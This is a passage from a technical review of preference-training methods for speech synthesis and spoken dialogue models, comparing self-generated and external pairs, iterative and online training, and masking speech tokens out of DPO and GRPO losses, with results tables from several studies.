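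Pairs can also come from a different model, but these seem less useful. Zhang and colleagues trained each of three restoration models on pairs from each of the three, using about 3,000 pairs per run. The table shows NISQA scores on one test set.

| Model trained | Before DPO | Pairs from the autoregressive model | Pairs from the masked model | Pairs from the flow-matching model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
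| Autoregressive | 4.535 | 4.867 | 4.604 | 4.783 |
| Masked | 4.346 | 4.321 | 4.652 | 4.468 |
| Flow-matching | 4.184 | 4.473 | 4.269 | 4.645 |

Each model improved most when trained on pairs it had generated itself. Training on another model's pairs sometimes did harm that the NISQA score didn't reflect. For example, the flow-matching model's pairs raised the masked model's NISQA score but lowered the similarity in content between its output and the clean speech from 0.822 to 0.802.

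Zhang and colleagues suggest that each type of model has its own direction of improvement. To test this, they represented every reading as a vector, subtracted the rejected vector from the chosen one, and compared the directions of these differences. The average cosine similarity was 0.0045 to 0.0102 between pairs from the same model and 0.0005 to 0.0072 between pairs from different models. The higher range for pairs from the same model fits their idea, but a cosine of 0.01 means two directions are almost unrelated, so the training results are better evidence than this explanation of them.

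### Regenerating the pairs

Iterative training replaces one long run on fixed pairs with several shorter ones:

1. Sample several readings of each text from the current model.
2. Score them, and pair a good reading with a bad one.
3. Train on the new pairs for a limited number of steps.
4. Sample again from the trained model, either keeping the original reference model or replacing it with the latest version.

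The scoring can use any criterion that matters for the task. For example, *Align-SLM* (Lin et al., 2025) ranks spoken continuations by their meaning and reports gains on models that work without text.

The choice of reference model affects how far the trained model can drift. Replacing the reference at the start of a round resets every margin to zero. If the log-likelihood of good speech falls by 20 nats relative to the reference in each of three rounds, it has fallen by 60 nats in total, although each round's records show a fall of only 20. A developer who updates the reference should therefore keep scoring a fixed probe against the original model.

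If the original model is kept as the reference, the loss still reflects the total drift from it. However, a reading that the current model has just produced is, on average, more likely under that model than under the original. When such readings become the rejected responses, their pairs tend to start with a negative margin and take longer to lose their influence on training. None of the speech studies directly compares keeping the original reference with replacing it.

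*No Verifiable Reward For Prosody* updates the reference model each round. People label a few hundred pairs, and DPO trains on them while keeping the model close to the version that started the round. Two rounds produced the modest rise in listener ratings described earlier. Because each round needs so few labels, the method suits qualities such as prosody that no automatic score captures well.

*TangoFlux* (2024) gives a more direct argument for regeneration. The model turns written descriptions into sounds. In every round, the team generated new candidates and ranked them with an automatic measure of how well each sound fits its description. When the team reused old data instead, performance levelled off sooner and then declined. TangoFlux is a flow-matching model with no token likelihoods, so the result only suggests what might happen with speech tokens.

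Training on fixed pairs can quickly become harmful. The error rate of Li and colleagues' model was 2.59 per cent after one pass through pairs ranked from its own outputs, and 31.32 per cent after a second pass through the same pairs. With the supervised loss, the rate rose only from 3.03 to 3.25 per cent. This is a strong reason to evaluate after every pass, even with ranked pairs. It doesn't prove that the age of the pairs caused the increase, because the second pass also doubled the amount of training, and Li and colleagues didn't try a second pass with fresh pairs.

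Fresh pairs don't guarantee improvement either. Vu and colleagues note that Tian and colleagues' model got worse after an extra round. GEPARD also drifted on unfamiliar material with an extra round. A new round corrects for the model's changes since the last one, but it also adds training and repeats any blind spots in the ranking.

### Bridge: starting with the model's own continuations

The staged method that Vu and colleagues tested is a compromise between the two sources. They call it Bridge and adapted it from a method for text models. The chosen responses in stage 1 have this form:

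$$y^{\mathrm{B}}=y^{\mathrm{E}}_{1:k}\oplus\tilde y,\qquad k=\lfloor r\,|y^{\mathrm{E}}|\rfloor,\qquad \tilde y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y^{\mathrm{E}}_{1:k})$$

Here $y^{\mathrm{E}}$ is the external reading in the model's own tokens, $r$ is the share of it to copy, $\tilde y$ is the model's own continuation, and $\oplus$ joins the two parts.

The idea is to train the model on chosen responses closer to its own output before training it on complete external ones. Copying more of the external speech generally made the constructed readings less probable under the model. The team copied 80 per cent of each Qwen3-TTS reading for both models, but only 60 per cent of each recording for CosyVoice and 40 per cent for GPT-SoVITS. The CosyVoice set built from Qwen3-TTS speech contained 57 hours of chosen speech, about 12 of which CosyVoice had generated.

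Each stage lasted one epoch, with the original model as the reference throughout. In stage 2, complete external readings replaced the mixed ones, and new readings from the partly trained model replaced the original rejected responses. Direct training kept the original rejected responses for both epochs.

The table gives the final WER for DPO with beta at 0.1, in per cent.

| Model and chosen speech | LibriTTS: before | Direct | Bridge | SEED-TTS Eval: before | Direct | Bridge |
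|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 4.26 | 4.27 | 6.33 | 5.77 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 | 3.27 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 2.60 | 3.48 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 9.50 | 4.27 | 5.25 | 4.87 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 | 7.54 | 7.01 | 4.27 | 4.46 | 4.64 |

With recordings, Bridge reduced the damage from direct DPO but never produced a better model than the original. With Qwen3-TTS speech, CosyVoice improved much less under Bridge than under direct DPO, while for GPT-SoVITS, Bridge helped on one test set and hurt on the other. With the other losses, neither method was consistently better.

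The apparent recovery of GPT-SoVITS on LibriTTS after Bridge training on recordings may be due to an evaluation or copying error. Under all four losses, the published speaker similarity and NISQA scores match the original model's to three decimal places, and WER differs by at most 0.01 points. Four differently trained models are unlikely to reproduce the original's scores so exactly. The likelihood of the model's own earlier readings had also fallen by 0.37 to 0.86 nats per token, and the SEED-TTS Eval scores had changed, with all four models making more word errors than the original.

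### What went wrong in Bridge's second stage

The CosyVoice run with Qwen3-TTS speech is the most useful because the team also tested the model between stages. Stage 1 improved WER with all four losses. The next table shows the stage 2 results, with likelihood changes in nats per token on the stage 2 pairs.

| Loss | Change in WER (points) | Change for chosen responses | Change for rejected responses | Chosen responses that gained likelihood |
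|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.04 | −0.004 | −0.542 | 47.4% |
| WPO | +1.01 | −0.012 | −0.445 | 43.1% |
| APO-zero | −0.01 | +0.045 | −0.360 | 98.8% |
| NCA | +0.01 | +0.002 | −0.099 | 50.7% |

The 95 per cent intervals for the two increases are 0.68 to 1.50 points for DPO and 0.68 to 1.39 for WPO. Stage 2 therefore undid the earlier improvement with both losses. WPO's final WER was clearly worse than before any training, while the interval for DPO's overall change included zero.

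Vu and colleagues suggest that training with the new rejected responses may have pushed the model away from what it had just learned. Their figures partly support this. After stage 1 of DPO, CosyVoice had a WER of 3.19 per cent, while the Qwen3-TTS readings of the same test texts had 3.08 per cent. If the training texts were similar, the chosen and rejected readings in stage 2 were almost equally accurate on average. Nobody ranked the individual pairs, so in many of them the rejected reading could have been at least as accurate as the chosen one.

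The drop in the rejected responses' likelihood can't fully explain the damage. The drop was larger in stage 1 of DPO, at 0.775 nats per token, yet WER improved. APO-zero also lowered the rejected responses' likelihood substantially in stage 2 without affecting WER. The lack of any gain in the chosen responses' likelihood can't explain the damage by itself either, because NCA also barely changed that likelihood and stayed stable.

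The main difficulty is that the preferred and rejected responses changed together between the stages, and the optimiser restarted. The team also recalculated each pair's weight using the partly trained model, so different pairs may have dominated the training.

The fixed reference is another possible cause. Relative to the original model, complete Qwen3-TTS readings had lost 0.16 nats per token after stage 1 of DPO, or 32 nats for a 200-token reading, while the new rejected readings had gained likelihood on average. A typical pair would therefore start stage 2 with a margin of −32 nats or lower. To reach a 99 per cent preference at a beta of 0.1, its margin would need to rise by at least 78 nats instead of the usual 46, giving the model more room to drift.

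To separate these causes, a researcher could start from the same stage 1 model and change one thing at a time. The most informative run would switch to complete external readings but keep the old rejected responses. If WER stayed low, the new rejected responses would be the most likely cause. Another run could keep the new responses but rank each pair by WER, dropping pairs in which the external reading was no better.

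### Generating new speech throughout training

Online training takes regeneration to its limit by sampling from the current model at every step. NVIDIA's documentation for Magpie-TTS contrasts DPO, which needs its preference data in advance, with GRPO, which generates candidates during training. In GRPO's standard form, each reading $i$ in a group gets an advantage that depends on its reward $R_i$:

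$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

Training raises the likelihood of readings with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If four readings have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, their advantages are about 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71. If all four rewards are equal, the reward produces no update. By contrast, a DPO pair that always favours the recording still trains the model to prefer it over the model's own reading, even after the model's readings have become just as good.

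GRPO has no fixed chosen response whose likelihood could fall, but it can still make good speech less likely. A poor reward can also ruin the output, as happened with the monotone Korean speech.

*Align2Speak* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2026) uses a speech recogniser to guide online training for languages with little data. It reports better results with GRPO than with DPO on prepared pairs. This supports NVIDIA's general preference for the online method, but it can't show how much of the advantage comes from fresh samples. GRPO also learns from every reading in a group instead of two, takes account of how much better one reading is than another, and uses a different loss. Isolating the effect of fresh samples would require two DPO runs with the same ranking rule and number of updates, one on stored pairs and the other on pairs sampled from the current model.

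Sampling at every step slows training, because each new reading must be decoded and scored before the model can learn from it. It is impractical when people have to judge the speech. For qualities like prosody, short rounds with a few hundred human-labelled pairs are a more realistic way to keep the training data close to what the model currently produces.

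## Can speech tokens be left out of the preference loss?

Yes, and in spoken dialogue models this has worked better than including them when the preference is about an answer's content. The developer computes the preference loss on the text tokens alone, so the loss doesn't directly raise or lower the likelihood of any speech token. Training can still lower speech-token likelihoods because speech and text share weights, and a text-only loss can't directly train the model to produce a better tone or timbre.

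Preference training on speech tokens has also worked well, mainly when both responses in a pair have the same words and differ only in sound. The kind of difference between the paired responses therefore seems to matter more than whether the loss includes speech tokens.

### The masked loss

StepFun first ran DPO on all the tokens of its interleaved model and found that the text and audio sometimes no longer matched. In *Step-Audio-AQAA*, the team suspects that DPO had partly damaged the model's ability to generate speech tokens. It then masked the audio tokens, leaving their terms out of the loss:

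$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t:\,y^+_t\notin A}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})}-\sum_{t:\,y^-_t\notin A}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})}\right]\right)$$

Here $A$ is the set of audio tokens. They stay in the context $y_{<t}$, so the model still uses earlier speech when it predicts the next text token.

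Ten seconds of StepFun's speech takes about 417 audio tokens and perhaps 40 text tokens, so masking the audio tokens removes about 91 per cent of the terms. It also changes the effect of beta. With a beta of 0.1, a 99 per cent preference requires a margin of 46 nats. For two responses of this length, that is a gap of 0.10 nats per token over all 457 tokens, but 1.15 over the 40 text tokens. The log-probability of each text token therefore has to change much more before the pair loses its influence, so a beta that suits the full loss may be too small for the masked one.

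StepFun published no comparison of the two losses, no speech-token likelihoods, and no figures for how often text and audio disagreed. The final model's scores can't substitute for these results, because weight averaging left only a small share of the DPO change in that model.

### Why preference scores give speech tokens a noisy signal

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, make the most detailed case for masking. They studied VITA-Audio, which interleaves text and speech tokens in one stream, and Kimi-Audio, which generates them in parallel. Because log-likelihoods add up over tokens, the gradient of the loss splits into a text part and a speech part:

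$$\nabla_\theta L=\nabla_\theta L^{(T)}+\nabla_\theta L^{(S)}$$

The team computed the text and speech parts separately under supervised training, DPO and GRPO. The cosine similarity between them averaged close to zero but varied widely. Under the preference losses, the text part was much larger than the speech part.

Their explanation is that one score for a whole reply carries little information about each speech token. Suppose the model samples four replies and one scores highest because it has the right answer. Training on all tokens then makes that reply's speech tokens more likely too, including the ones that encode a clumsy pause. Over many replies, these unintended effects should roughly cancel. With only four replies per update, they leave random changes in the shared weights, which can build up and disturb prosody and timbre.

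The near-zero cosine between the text and speech gradients is weaker evidence than it may seem that masking speech tokens protects speech, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions almost always have a cosine near zero. It also compares gradients under the same training objective, whereas a test of masking would compare the text part of the preference gradient with the gradient that raises the likelihood of good speech.

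A separate experiment tested whether AI judges can rank speech. For each model, the team took 40 prompts and sampled about eight replies to each. People rated each reply's content from a transcript and its delivery from the audio, both on a scale of 1 to 5, and five AI judges did the same. The table shows how well each judge's ranking of the replies to a prompt matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

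| Judge | VITA-Audio, content | VITA-Audio, delivery | Kimi-Audio, content | Kimi-Audio, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.699 | 0.294 | 0.700 | 0.505 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.623 | 0.201 | 0.573 | 0.230 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.583 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.500 | 0.092 | 0.539 | 0.234 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.383 | 0.098 | 0.455 | 0.195 |

Every judge ranked content better than delivery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the rewards for training, was close to guessing on VITA-Audio's delivery.

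Some of the difference may come from the replies themselves. People's ratings of replies to the same prompt had a variance of about 1.07 for VITA-Audio's content but only 0.39 for its delivery (0.91 and 0.51 for Kimi-Audio). If eight replies sound nearly alike, even a good judge will struggle to rank them. The choice of judge also matters, since Gemini 3 Flash ranked Kimi-Audio's delivery about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked VITA-Audio's content. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better audio judge might change their findings.

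### A gate between preferences and supervised training

Their method applies GRPO to text tokens only and adds a supervised loss on good examples, which covers both text and speech tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{(T)}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}$$

The supervised part is an anchor for the speech. At each step $t$ the model samples four spoken replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro listens to them and scores each from 1 to 5. A gate then sets the weight on preferences from those scores $R_t$:

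$$\lambda^{\mathrm{raw}}_t=0.8\;\sigma\big(k(\max R_t-3)\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R_t)}{4},\qquad \lambda_t=0.1\,\lambda^{\mathrm{raw}}_t+0.9\,\lambda_{t-1}$$

The sigmoid factor is small unless at least one reply is acceptable, and $k$ sets how sharply it rises. The variance factor is small unless the replies differ in quality, and it can't exceed 1 because 4 is the largest possible variance on a five-point scale. The preference weight therefore never goes above 0.8, which leaves at least 20 per cent for supervised training. The table gives three examples with $k$ set to 1 for illustration.

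| Scores of the four replies | Variance | Raw preference weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | 2.50 | 0.44 |
| 4, 4, 4, 3 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The smoothed weight started at about 0.1 to 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55 during training. The published formula gives those later values only if the average variance is at least 1.75 to 2.75. So either Gemini's scores during training varied far more than people's ratings of the original models, or the code differs from the formula.

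### Results with and without speech tokens

The next table shows average scores on two benchmarks. OpenAudioBench tests knowledge and reasoning using the model's text output. In VStyle, Gemini 2.5 Pro rates the spoken output from 1 to 5 for acoustic attributes, style instructions, role play and empathy.

| Model | Training | OpenAudioBench | VStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-Audio | None | 55.0 | 2.55 |
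| | Supervised only | 50.7 | 2.59 |
| | DPO, all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| | DPO, text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 |
| | GRPO, all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 |
| | GRPO, text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 |
| | Gated mixture | 57.6 | 2.91 |
| Kimi-Audio | None | 69.1 | 2.56 |
| | Supervised only | 64.9 | 2.71 |
| | DPO, all tokens | 61.8 | 1.70 |
| | GRPO, all tokens | 69.2 | 2.65 |
| | Gated mixture | 70.8 | 2.90 |

The two DPO runs on VITA-Audio are the clearest evidence for masking speech tokens. When the loss included them, the average speech score fell close to the bottom of the scale and the average text score also dropped sharply. When the loss included only text tokens, both averages stayed near their starting values. The difference was much smaller with GRPO, and training Kimi-Audio on all its tokens slightly improved its speech. Chen and colleagues give no text-only results for Kimi-Audio, so they can't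 isolate the effect of masking on that model.

They also varied the mixture on VITA-Audio. The reasoning score in the next table is the average over four text benchmarks, and the original model's average was 51.9. The supervised loss covered all tokens in every row.

| Tokens in the GRPO loss | Preference weight | Reasoning | VStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fixed at 0.5 | 48.70 | 2.48 |
| All | Gated | 48.84 | 2.50 |
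| Text | Fixed at 0.5 | 52.60 | 2.60 |
| Text | Fixed at 0.3 | 49.94 | 2.72 |
| Text | Gated, without smoothing | 53.15 | 2.53 |
| Text | Gated | 55.24 | 2.92 |

When the preference loss included all tokens, the model ended below its starting point on both measures despite the supervised anchor. Masking the speech tokens improved both measures at both weight settings. Smoothing the gate raised the VStyle score from 2.53 to 2.92, almost as large a gain as masking gave. When the team sampled eight replies per step, smoothing raised the score from 2.66 to 2.90.

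In a blind test of naturalness, people preferred the gated model's speech on 66 per cent of items and the original model's on 20 per cent. The paper reports 80 items in one place and 40 in another, but the percentages match whole numbers of items only if there were 80. The test compared the gated model with the model before preference training, so it supports the whole recipe, not masking in particular.

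### Noise or displacement?

*WavAlign* mainly uses GRPO, which has no fixed chosen response, and its argument is more about noisy gradients than likelihood displacement. Its DPO results are harder to explain by noise alone, because full-token DPO did far more damage than full-token GRPO, even though both spread a single judgement over every speech token. Displacement could explain the difference, but so could features of the GRPO runs, such as fresh samples, clipped updates and an explicit KL penalty.

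The paper plots how token probabilities changed, but the plot can't settle the matter because it is based on a reply that the trained model generated. Training makes the trained model's replies more likely on average, by the same kind of identity that makes the original model's replies less likely on average. Good speech could therefore have lost a great deal of likelihood without this showing in the plot.

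The source of the pairs doesn't explain the damage either. Chen and colleagues took the best and worst of eight replies from the model itself, which is safer in TTS than using recordings. But both samples in a TTS pair usually have the same words, while two replies to a question usually differ in wording. If a well-spoken reply is rejected because its answer is wrong, DPO lowers the likelihood of every speech token in it. This seems to me the most plausible reason full-token DPO is riskier in dialogue, though no one has tested it by changing only the wording of the pairs.

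Masking the speech tokens also doesn't keep the text output from degrading. On AdvBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, VITA-Audio's score fell from 94.1 to 71.3 after text-only DPO and to 65.0 after full-token DPO. Razin and colleagues traced a similar loss of refusals in text models to likelihood displacement.

### A model that listens while it speaks

In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) made the same decision about masking with Moshi, a full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time. Moshi processes 12.5 frames a second. In each frame, it produces one text token and eight audio tokens while receiving the user's audio as another stream.

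The team collected conversations between Moshi and its users and had a text model, Mistral Large 2, flag bad replies. Some had poor content, some interrupted the user, and some came too late or not at all. Mistral wrote better replies where needed, and a TTS model spoke them in Moshi's voice.

Early runs that used the likelihoods of both text and audio were unstable and performed poorly. Ideally, the loss would use the probability of the words however Moshi might speak them, but that means summing over every possible audio sequence. Wu and colleagues instead used the probability of the text tokens, given the audio:

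$$\pi^{T}(y\mid x)=\pi(T^{y}\mid x,A^{y},A'^{y})$$

Here $T^y$ is Moshi's text stream, $A^y$ its audio and $A'^y$ the user's audio. They put this into a length-normalised DPO loss and compared it with versions that also trained the audio tokens. The scores are average percentage accuracies on three question-answering tests and two safety tests, all measured from transcripts of the spoken output.

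| Training | Question answering | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| Preferences on text tokens | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| Preferences on text and audio, one combined margin | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| Preferences on text and audio, separate losses | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| Preferences on text, supervised loss on audio | 34.3 | 78.3 |

Adding audio tokens to the preference loss cancelled the gains on both measures. Wu and colleagues suggest that their chosen replies were better in content or timing but not necessarily in sound. If the rejected replies kept Moshi's original audio while the chosen ones used TTS audio, the model could also have lowered the loss by distinguishing the audio sources rather than the quality of the replies, as it can with recordings.

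The supervised audio loss gave the best safety score and the worst question-answering score. Supervised training alone also lowered VITA-Audio's knowledge scores in Chen and colleagues' work, so anchoring speech with a supervised loss can make answers somewhat less accurate.

### Timing and sound after text-only training

Wu and colleagues could teach timing without training any audio tokens because Moshi's text stream includes timing information. When Moshi has no new word piece to produce, it emits a padding token, so the text tokens determine when it says each word. StepFun's text tokens run ahead of the audio and don't include this information.

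Moshi's timing changed more than the team wanted. They counted the words Moshi produced before a run of 20 padding tokens (1.6 seconds). Training only on pairs where Moshi had wrongly stayed silent raised the count from 20.8 to 88.5 and made Moshi speak faster. With fewer such pairs in the mix, the count fell to 51.4. Raising beta from 0.3 to 2.0 cut it further, to 34.5, but lowered the question-answering score by one point. For live use, the team also applied a "padding multiplier" of 2, presumably to make padding tokens more likely.

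The sound changed too, although the loss contained no audio tokens. After training only on content pairs, Moshi sometimes made noises when the user was silent. The validation scores didn't always reveal such noises, so the team also tested the models by talking to them. Some runs performed best about 30 per cent of the way through the first pass over the data.

The effect of training on pronunciation depended on the voice. Wu and colleagues measured word error rate (WER) by comparing Moshi's text with a recogniser's transcript of its speech. After training, WER fell from 5.70 to 4.89 per cent for the model whose voice matched the training data, but rose from 3.78 to 5.88 per cent for a version with a slightly different voice. Early experiments with a very different voice suggested that training could diverge. Their explanation is that the text tokens depend on the audio context, so a mismatched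 voice in that context can disturb training even when the speech tokens are masked out of the loss.

We know little about how the trained model sounded to people, because the raters in the main evaluation read transcripts and couldn't judge timbre or tone. The learning rate for Moshi's main network was also very low, at 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 1/200 of the rate in Vu and colleagues' experiments. These results may therefore understate how much a text-only loss can change speech.

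### Training speech tokens with the words held fixed

Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, did train speech tokens with DPO, and the speech improved. Their turn-by-turn model first writes a transcript of the user's speech, then a text reply, then the spoken reply. For preferences about sound, they sampled ten spoken versions of the same text reply $S$ and used this difference in the DPO loss:

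$$\log\pi_\theta(Y^+\mid x,S)-\log\pi_\theta(Y^-\mid x,S)$$

Here $Y^+$ and $Y^-$ are the better and worse spoken versions of the same text. The loss doesn't include the text's likelihood, so this is the reverse of StepFun's mask.

Arora and colleagues built separate sets of preference pairs for estimated quality (UTMOS), intelligibility (WER) and emotional similarity to a human reply. A fourth set compared the content of text replies, and the loss for these pairs included only text tokens. They also tried applying the content preferences to text and speech together, and adding a supervised loss on speech, but the text-only version gave the strongest and most stable gains. These results support leaving speech tokens out of the loss for preferences about content and including them for preferences about sound.

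| Training | UTMOS | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.16 | 6.1% |
| One type of pair (quality for UTMOS, intelligibility for WER) | 3.06 | 3.3% |
| Content, quality and intelligibility pairs | 2.85 | 1.0% |
| The same, plus emotion pairs | 2.85 | 1.7% |

These gains are large and show no sign of collapse, but they don't rule out occasional failures, because the system generates ten spoken versions of every reply and keeps the one with the lowest WER. Even if half the versions were garbled, all ten would be garbled in only about one reply in a thousand. UTMOS was also used both to select the quality pairs and to score the result, and the starting score was low because the model imitated voices from telephone recordings. The figures come from a single training run.

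The team extended the method to a duplex model that speaks in two-second blocks. It adds up the log-likelihoods of the blocks and applies one preference to the whole reply:

$$\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid x)=\sum_b\log\pi_\theta(Y_b\mid \mathcal{H}_b)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_b$ is everything the model has heard and produced before block $b$. No block gets its own reward, so a fault in one block still affects the loss on all of them. Arora and colleagues report only content measures for this model. The perplexity of its transcripts under another language model fell from 42.3 to 25.0, meaning they became more predictable, while an AI judge's score barely changed (5.95 to 6.00). They therefore show gains in audio quality only for the turn-by-turn model.

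### Training only the faulty segment

A narrower mask can separate good speech tokens from bad ones. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) marked the faulty parts of CosyVoice's readings and focused the preference loss on them. Its method, FPO, uses a recogniser to find mispronounced words and a speech detector to find abnormal silences. A text model and human annotators find unnatural prosody.

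For a local fault such as a mispronunciation, they marked only the affected tokens. If the model repeated words or cut the text short, they marked everything from the start of the fault, because the speech after it is usually faulty too. The aim is to keep the preference loss from changing the likelihoods of correctly spoken tokens because of faults elsewhere.

They trained on 1,000 utterances and compared FPO with ordinary DPO and with RIO, which, like DPO, judges whole utterances but doesn't need pairs. A clip counts as bad if its UTMOS is below 3 or its WER is above 20 per cent. Each cell gives the Chinese result first and the English second.

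| Training | Character or word error rate (%) | Speaker similarity | UTMOS | Bad clips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.26 / 6.97 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 3.74 / 3.98 | 31 / 24 |
| DPO | 7.76 / 6.54 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 3.85 / 4.04 | 17 / 13 |
| RIO | 4.81 / 4.45 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 4.02 / 4.11 | 11 / 9 |
| FPO | 3.92 / 3.15 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 3.83 / 4.01 | 8 / 5 |

FPO had the fewest errors and bad clips, but it barely changed speaker similarity. This is expected if a loss mainly improves the tokens it covers, since a poor voice match usually affects the whole utterance. RIO achieved most of FPO's reduction in error rates without marking segments, so DPO's weak result isn't enough to show that whole-utterance training is the problem.

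The exact loss is also unclear. Yao and colleagues say they compute it only on the marked segments, but their published formula puts the likelihoods of the whole utterances inside the sigmoid. Read literally, the formula would just give more weight to pairs with more marked tokens.

### The cost of masking

A text-only loss can't use a pair of responses that differ only in tone. If the text comes first, as in Arora and colleagues' model, the two responses have the same text tokens in the same contexts, so the margin is always zero and the gradients cancel. In an interleaved model, the later text tokens follow different speech in each response, so the margin can change a little. Training on that margin makes the words more likely after well-spoken audio and less likely after badly spoken audio, but it doesn't directly make the good delivery more likely.

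Supervised training can supply some of the training on sound that is lost when speech tokens are left out of the preference loss. StepFun's evaluators rated its model above Kimi-Audio and Qwen-Omni for control of emotion in speech, although its DPO loss contained no audio tokens. The gains in *WavAlign* are less clearly improvements in sound. On VITA-Audio, the gated mixture scored 0.32 points higher than supervised training on VStyle, but about four fifths of that gain came from empathy, where word choice probably matters a great deal. On style instructions, the mixture scored slightly lower than supervised training (2.25 against 2.29).

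Combining content and sound preferences doesn't always solve the problem. Arora and colleagues' model got closer to the emotion of human speech when they trained it on emotion pairs alone. When they added the other three types of pairs, it ended further away than before training. They suspect that the content preferences favoured safe, generic replies that offered less scope for expression.

### Shared weights can still change the speech

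The mask protects speech tokens only from the direct push. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the log-likelihood of some good speech, and let $g_T^+$ and $g_T^-$ be the gradients for the text tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A small masked step changes the log-likelihood of that speech by approximately

$$\eta\,c\,\langle g_s,\;g_T^+-g_T^-\rangle$$

When the inner product is negative, the speech becomes less likely even though the loss includes none of its tokens. A supervised loss on speech can offset this drop, which is a good reason to keep one alongside the mask.

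The noises that Moshi made during silences suggest that such side effects occur, and so do VITA-Audio's results after text-only DPO. VITA-Audio's average VStyle score hardly changed, but its score for acoustic attributes fell from 2.26 to 2.03 and its score for style instructions fell from 1.76 to 1.64, while its empathy score rose from 4.01 to 4.38.

These changes could also come from the wording of the replies, since text-only training changes what the model writes and the new replies may be longer or harder to speak well. A developer can separate the two explanations by measuring the likelihoods of the speech tokens in fixed probes before and after masked training. If those likelihoods hold steady while new replies sound worse, the new wording is the more likely cause. If they fall sharply, changes to the shared weights have affected the speech, and the run needs a stronger anchor or smaller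 updates even though its loss contains only text.
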